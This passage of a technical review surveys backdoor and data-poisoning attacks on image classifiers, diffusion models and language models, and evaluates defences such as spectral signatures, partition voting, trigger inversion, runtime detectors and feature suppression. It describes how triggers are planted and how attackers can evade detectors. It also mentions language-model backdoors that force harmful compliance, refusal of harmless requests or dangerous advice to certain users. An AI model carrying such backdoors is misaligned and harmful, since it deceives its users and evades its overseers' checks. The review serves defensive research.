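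These numbers probably understate how much effectiveness attackers lose when they cannot change the loss. Li and colleagues tested the poison-only version only in its easier form, where any wrong answer counts as a success. Even the attacker who controlled training had more trouble steering images to a chosen class, succeeding 67.5% of the time with one surrogate. The trigger's effect on the classifier also depends on the surrogate. Against a transformer, the default attack caused errors on only 35.4% of triggered images.

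Leaving the loss unchanged limits attackers more when they want something that the ordinary loss doesn't teach. BadDiffusion can't work without triggered starting noise, and BadT2I, which beat Pan and colleagues' data-only attack, trains the model to imitate a clean copy of itself. Lu and colleagues' faint trigger barely worked when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in the ordinary way. As a rough rule, attackers who can't change the loss give up little if the model only has to learn an extra pattern, but a lot if it has to treat triggered inputs in a way that no set of training examples can demonstrate.

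### Stronger backdoors, different attackers

Attacks that leave the training loss unchanged are arguably the lesser worry, because an attacker who runs the training has more control. They can set the balance between clean and poisoned examples, add a loss term that hides the backdoor from detectors, and stop when the success rate is high enough. They could also penalise the clustering that Carlini and Terzis measured, and they can test the model and discard it if it's no good. Someone who can only post poisoned pictures online gets one attempt and usually doesn't learn whether it worked.

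The objection is mostly right about strength but less reliable about stealth, because changing the objective can do visible damage. Li and colleagues also built a version of DIFF2 that turns an ordinary patch into an adversarial pattern during purification, which requires changing the noise that the network has to predict. Its success rate was 87.3%, higher than the default attack's, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 80.6%. When they adapted TrojDiff to the same task, clean accuracy fell to 59% in one variant and 23% in the other, and a victim would notice either drop.

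The usual reply is that the two threats come from different people, and Li and colleagues separate them this way. One attacker publishes a finished model and hopes that people will download it. The other only contaminates the data that a victim uses to fine-tune a model from a legitimate source. The second attacker can't use the first one's stronger method because they have no access to the model. A company that trains everything itself with code it has checked is safe from the publisher of a bad model, but it is still exposed to whoever owns an expired domain that its training data links to.

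That seems correct, and it's a good reason not to treat protection against one as protection against the other. It doesn't settle which deserves more attention. More people can attempt data poisoning, but most of them will have less skill, less information and no way to check their work. Li and colleagues point out that researchers found over 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, whereas Carlini and colleagues found no malicious use of split-view poisoning. (Those models were dangerous because loading them could run hostile code, so they aren't evidence of backdoors in the weights either.)

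Some attackers belong to both groups. A contractor who trains a model for a client could alter the loss or poison the data. If the client reviews the code but not the dataset, poisoning is safer for the contractor, even if the backdoor is weaker.

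## Defences when the training code is clean

A developer whose training code is clean can check the data, limit how much any one example influences training, test the finished model, or monitor its inputs and outputs during use. Each of these defences assumes something about the attack, such as what the trigger looks like or how many poisoned examples there are, and may fail if that assumption is wrong.

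### Tracing and filtering the data

A provenance record lists where each training example came from and when the developer collected it. Carlini and colleagues recommended image hashes, which stop an attacker who buys an expired domain but not one who posted the poison before the dataset's maker collected it. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots of articles in a random order or leaving out edits that moderators haven't had time to review.

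Records of where training data came from are also useful after an attack. A developer who catches one annotator or website supplying poison can use them to remove everything else from the same source. This works less well if the attacker used many accounts or domains.

Filters check the content of examples, so they can detect poison only if it is measurably unusual. A filter that measures how predictable a text is would probably catch the gibberish documents Souly and colleagues used, but not the ordinary-looking declarations Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in an agent.

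### Outliers in a model's internal features

Poison that looks normal to a person may still stand out inside a network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender first trains a network on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way. For every image labelled "bird", the defender records the feature vector $h_i$ from a late layer, then computes the average $\mu$ of these vectors and the direction $v$ along which they vary most. Each image gets the score

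$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores, does the same for the other classes, and retrains from scratch.

A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned, and that their features lie a distance $\Delta$ from those of the clean birds. The gap between the two groups adds

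$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. The method finds the poison if this exceeds the largest natural variance, $\sigma^2$. With 500 stamped trucks among 5,000 real birds, $\Delta$ has to be about 3.5 times $\sigma$. With only 20 stamped images in a class of 5,000, as in the smaller Checkerboard attack, it has to be about 16 times $\sigma$.

The method assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class, but not too rare, and that the network represents them differently from clean images. Correctly labelled poison is probably harder to find, because a picture of a bird with the trigger stamped on it still has the features of a bird. If the poison is too rare to stand out, training an image generator on the data may make the trigger more common in the generated images, as Pan and colleagues found.

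### Splitting the training set

Some defences limit the effect of poison without trying to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding one example affects only one part. All $k$ classifiers vote on the class of each image.

One added example can therefore change at most one vote. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is certain to survive

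$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added examples, provided that the current winner also wins ties. The margin is divided by two because a changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

Suppose 50 classifiers classify a road sign, and 34 vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 4 for "warning". If ten poisoned examples each change one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 24 to 22. An eleventh produces a tie at 23. Altering an existing example can change two votes, because the old version leaves one part of the training data and the new version may enter another.

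The guarantee also applies to images with a trigger. If the sign has a sticker on it and "stop" wins by this margin, ten added examples can't have changed the result for that exact image. The defender only has to assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, and doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like, whether the labels are false, or how the attacker chose the poison.

The vote is less accurate than a single network trained on all the data, because each classifier learns from only a small part of it. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, each classifier had about 1,000 training images, and the vote was right about 70% of the time. A network trained on the whole dataset usually gets more than 90%. However, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against nine added images. On MNIST, which is much easier, at least half had a guarantee against more than 500.

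Nine images is a low limit, since stamping 20 was enough for Checkerboard to succeed more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10. For language models, withstanding the gibberish attack's 250 documents would require a margin of about 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models, each pretrained separately on a tiny share of the text.

Defenders can also change the training loss. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested four additional training objectives as defences on a small dataset of flower photographs. The most effective encourages a network to represent images of the same class similarly. It lowered the average attack success rate from 82% to 51% with little loss of accuracy, but a backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous. Another, which blends the representations of pairs of images, did not reduce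 the average success rate.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a finished classifier

Someone who downloads a trained model may have no access to the training data but can search the model for a trigger. This is called trigger inversion. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the best-known version in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class $t$, the defender uses a few clean images $x_i$ to look for a small patch that makes the classifier assign all of them to that class:

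$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\; t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The first term is low when the classifier labels all the patched images as class $t$, and the second penalises large masks. Making a clean classifier label every image "bird" requires changing a large area of each image. If the classifier has a BadNets backdoor for "bird", changing a few pixels in a corner may be enough. The defender compares the masks for all classes and suspects any class whose mask is much smaller than the rest.

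The method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch and that only a few classes are targets. A pattern blended into the whole image doesn't have a small mask, and a trigger that differs from image to image has no single pattern to recover. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have recently favoured triggers that vary because defenders had become good at identifying fixed ones.

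A person can also do part of the search by eye. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) make a suspect classifier less sensitive to tiny pixel changes. They add random noise to many copies of an image, clean the copies with a separate denoising network, and take the classifier's most common answer. They then look for large changes to the image that alter this answer. If the classifier is poisoned, the altered images tend to contain dense spots of colour, often in the colours of the trigger, rather than the mostly diffuse noise seen with a clean classifier.

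### Starting noise in diffusion models

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2024) and *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describe trigger inversion for diffusion models. Both mainly target the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks, which put a trigger into the starting noise.

BadDiffusion's altered loss gives Elijah something to look for. At the last training step, a poisoned input is almost pure noise plus the trigger $r$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon + k_T\,r$. Averaged over many random draws of $\epsilon$, the noise cancels out and only a multiple of the trigger remains. The defender therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that makes

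$$\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau\;\Big\|$$

small, where $\lambda$ is a constant set by the defender. If the pattern is the real trigger, adding it to different starting noises should produce nearly the same picture each time. The defender can then retrain the model to treat noise with the pattern like any other noise. TERD makes a first estimate of the trigger in a similar way and refines it over several denoising steps. It then checks whether new inputs look more like ordinary noise or noise with the trigger.

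Lin and colleagues tested TERD and Elijah in the BackdoorDM benchmark. TERD flagged every triggered input and no clean ones for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Elijah's repairs were less reliable. The table gives the average squared difference between the triggered output and the attacker's picture, which a successful repair should raise.

| Attack | Before Elijah | After Elijah |
|---|---|---|
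| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| InviBackdoor (a faint trigger) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

BadDiffusion also scored 0.36 with a sampler it doesn't work with, so Elijah probably disabled this backdoor completely. Elijah had no effect on InviBackdoor.

These attacks all change how training mixes images with noise, which poisoned data alone can't do, to teach the network to react to its starting noise. In Pan and colleagues' data-only attack, the square appears whatever the starting noise. Elijah and TERD would probably find nothing in such a model, so a clean result from them wouldn't show that its training data was clean. Both defences would also miss some attacks that alter the loss, including BadT2I, whose trigger is in the prompt.

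Lin and colleagues included Pan and colleagues' attack in their benchmark, but the defence results they report don't cover it.

### Checking inputs and outputs in use

A company that offers an image generator can also screen each request. *UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, describes a method that uses only the request and the resulting pictures. The defender makes several slightly different versions of the input by adding a little random noise to the starting noise or a random phrase to the prompt. The model generates a picture from each version. An image encoder converts the pictures into lists of numbers, and the defender measures how similar the lists are to one another. If they are too similar, the defender rejects the request.

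The method assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in the input, so small changes to the input don't affect the output. This is true of backdoors that always produce the same picture, but less true of those that only add a patch, because the rest of the picture still varies. Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one) of nearly 1 for models without captions and 0.9 for models with them.

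Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, got much lower scores for UFID on a wider range of prompt triggers. Their own detector, TNC-Detect, looks at the noise that the model predicts during denoising. These predictions usually change smoothly from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes them jump at certain steps, as the backdoor pulls the picture towards the attacker's target. For each step $t$ and prompt $c$, they measure

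$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions. The defender first runs 500 clean prompts to learn the usual average $\mu_t$ and spread $\sigma_t$ at each step. The detector flags a new prompt if, at any monitored step,

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) > \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $k_t$ is larger at steps where clean prompts vary little, which reduces false alarms. An outside auditor can run this test without seeing the model's weights, but the service provider has to share the noise predictions.

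The table gives the accuracy of three detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The third, NaviT2I, masks parts of the prompt and measures how the model's internal activity changes in the first denoising step.

| Attack | How the attacker plants the backdoor | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single-token trigger | Altered loss | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | Altered loss | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
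| VillanDiffusion, trigger in caption | Standard loss on paired clean and poisoned examples | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| EvilEdit | Edited weights | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| DreamBooth backdoor | Fine-tuning on a few pictures of the wrong object | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

TNC-Detect did best on every attack, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time on the last two. On SDXL, a larger model, its average accuracy over four attacks was 78.5%. Nearly all prompts sent to a real service are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate could mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. The detector also becomes unreliable if the user's guidance setting differs from the one used for the clean prompts.

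Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by adding a loss term that keeps neighbouring noise predictions similar. This weakened detection but also made the pictures worse. An attacker who controls only the training data couldn't add this term.

The VillanDiffusion result may be the most relevant to data poisoning because that attack uses the standard loss, but its backdoor always produces the same picture, which makes it easy to detect. Wang and colleagues did not test a backdoor planted by a small share of poisoned examples. They also did not test Nightshade or Pan and colleagues' attack, where the trigger is a normal request. A developer who doesn't know which words such attacks affect might include some of them in the 500 "clean" prompts.

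Changing the prompt sometimes disables a trigger that hasn't been detected. In the BackdoorDM benchmark, Lin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in prompts meant to turn dogs into cats. This reduced one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 40.0%, but BadT2I's success rate rose from 40.3% to 83.3%.

T2IShield looks for a trigger word in the network's attention patterns and edits the model to ignore it. In tests against five attacks, it reduced all their success rates to zero, but accuracy on clean prompts also fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. Either the edits ruined the models or something went wrong in the test, so these figures don't show that the defence works.

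### Features shared by language-model backdoors

Searching for triggers one at a time is especially difficult in language models because a trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a fact about the user. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) examines whether different backdoors use the same internal features.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a very long list. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and measured how much each feature $i$ changed on average:

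$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{backdoored},\,i} - z_{\text{clean},\,i}\big]$$

where $z$ is the strength of the feature. For Qwen3-8B, they listed the ten features that changed most under each of three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a threatening message, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

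Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a sentiment-misclassification backdoor by 96%. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. So the backdoors overlap in the features they use, but no single feature controls them all.

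A detector trained only on the harmful-request backdoor, then tested on that backdoor and others, had average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models. This is better than guessing but too low for the detector to block prompts automatically.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses the features during training, was more effective. The developer removes the chosen features from the model's internal activity while fine-tuning it, so the model can't easily use them to learn a backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3%, and of a backdoor that gives dangerous advice to users in a certain country from 89% to 2%. On Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that cause refusals were also harder to prevent, probably because they share features with ordinary safety training.

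This defence suits data poisoning well, because the developer can use it without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned. However, the developer needs a suitable sparse autoencoder and some backdoors of their own to find the features. Mahmoud and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning or editing weights, and backdoors from pretraining, such as the one in Hu and colleagues' command-line agents, may not use the same features.

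### Removing a backdoor with clean training

A developer who suspects a backdoor could continue training the model on data they trust. In 2020, Truong and colleagues found this very effective. They trained three image classifiers, pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned data, with false labels and a trigger on a tenth of the images in the target class. They then trained the classifiers for a few more epochs on a clean set a quarter as large as the poisoned one. The table gives the most successful trigger for each network and dataset.

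| Network | Dataset | Trigger | Attack success before | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Flowers | Black square | 75% | 8% |
| NasNet | Flowers | Black square | 65% | 18% |
| NasNet-Mobile | Flowers | Black square | 33% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | Wave pattern | 90% | 6% |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | Black square | 74% | 9% |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | Wave pattern | 79% | 8% |

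Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. In Manoj and Blum's theory, clean data doesn't counteract a trigger it never contains. Extra training on clean data removes the backdoor anyway, probably because the parameters keep moving and there are no longer any poisoned examples to correct a change that weakens it.

This forgetting isn't guaranteed. Truong and colleagues found that backdoors with strong triggers covering the whole image sometimes survived. Their clean set was also fairly large, about 9,500 images for CIFAR-10, and came from the same source as the poisoned one. In language models, the agent backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, though the examples in those stages were of a different kind from the poisoned documents.

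Newer repair methods haven't clearly solved the problem. Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 methods against eight attacks in more than 122,000 experiments. The attacks included some that only alter the data and others, like WaNet, that need control of training. All the methods start with a trained model and a small set of clean images. Some remove neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, while others use specialised fine-tuning. Results varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones.

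Wang and colleagues report better results for diffusion models. Once TNC-Detect has flagged a prompt, the developer asks a language model for 100 variations that keep its wording. A second model that doesn't react to the trigger draws the correct pictures. The developer then trains the backdoored model to follow these pictures, mainly at the denoising steps where the detector found a jump. Across four attacks, none of them data-only, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, and image quality on clean prompts stayed about the same. The repair took about three minutes on one GPU, but it requires a prompt that contains the trigger and another model that handles the prompt correctly.

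### Other triggers that still work

Most papers judge a repair by testing the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this isn't enough, because different patterns can lead to the same place in a network's internal representation. They describe the backdoor by the average change that the trigger causes in the features of a chosen layer:

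$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

In one CIFAR-10 classifier, moving the features of clean images in this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. Abad and colleagues then searched for faint changes to each image that would make the classifier predict the target class and also move the image's features in this direction.

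On CIFAR-10, a repair method called BAN reduced the original triggers' success rates to 8–21%, but the new patterns still worked on 74–87% of images. After another method, NAD, the original triggers worked 7–10% of the time and the new patterns 63–85%. A defender who tested only the original trigger would have considered most of these models repaired.

It's less certain that the new patterns used what was left of the backdoor. Abad and colleagues computed a separate pattern for every image, changing each pixel by up to an eighth of its full range, and ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial changes of this size. The main comparison with clean models tested only the original triggers, which did no better than chance. Showing that the repaired models were still unusually vulnerable would require running the same search on a model that had never been poisoned.

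Sun and colleagues made new triggers for poisoned classifiers without having the original trigger or the training data. They turned the coloured spots found by their inspection method into patches, by copying the colour or cutting out part of the altered image. Each patch worked on many images, often as effectively as the original trigger. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, so poisoning had made the classifiers vulnerable to other people's triggers as well as the attacker's.

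However, Sun and colleagues' method is limited to patch triggers, and they mostly picked out the spots themselves, which they acknowledge could have biased the results. The models they attacked had also not been repaired. Neither paper shows that a single new patch can work on many images after a repair, and Abad and colleagues leave the search for one to future work.

Even so, their results support testing a repaired model with more than the original trigger. They also suggest that a defender can discover a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

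### Limits in principle

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that no method can detect every backdoor from the training data alone. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a dataset contain a red ring, and all of these are labelled "bird". An attacker may have added the rings, or a bird sanctuary may put red rings on its birds. If both explanations lead to identical datasets, a detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

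A detector therefore has to assume something about how triggers differ from natural features. Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, and the spectral signatures method assumes that poisoned images stand apart from the rest of their class. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they give a detection method with guarantees when this is true. The clean-image attacks that use a natural feature such as clouds are particularly hard to detect, because the feature is real and only some of the labels are false.

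Some defences don't have this limit. A provenance record contains information that isn't in the images, such as who supplied the photographs with rings. Splitting the training set doesn't require anyone to tell triggers from natural features.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved a different kind of limit, using assumptions from cryptography. In one construction, the attacker adds a hidden check to the model so that it gives the attacker's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the model can't find one on which it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Someone who examined the model's internals might still see the check.

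Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the full network and its training data, but the proof covers only certain simple models. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the data provided and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The loss and the data are unchanged, so this is a loss-free attack but not a poison-only one.

Both constructions assume an attacker who trains the model. Someone who only supplies data can't add a signature check to the finished model or choose the random numbers used in training, so these proofs don't show that data poisoning can create an undetectable backdoor.
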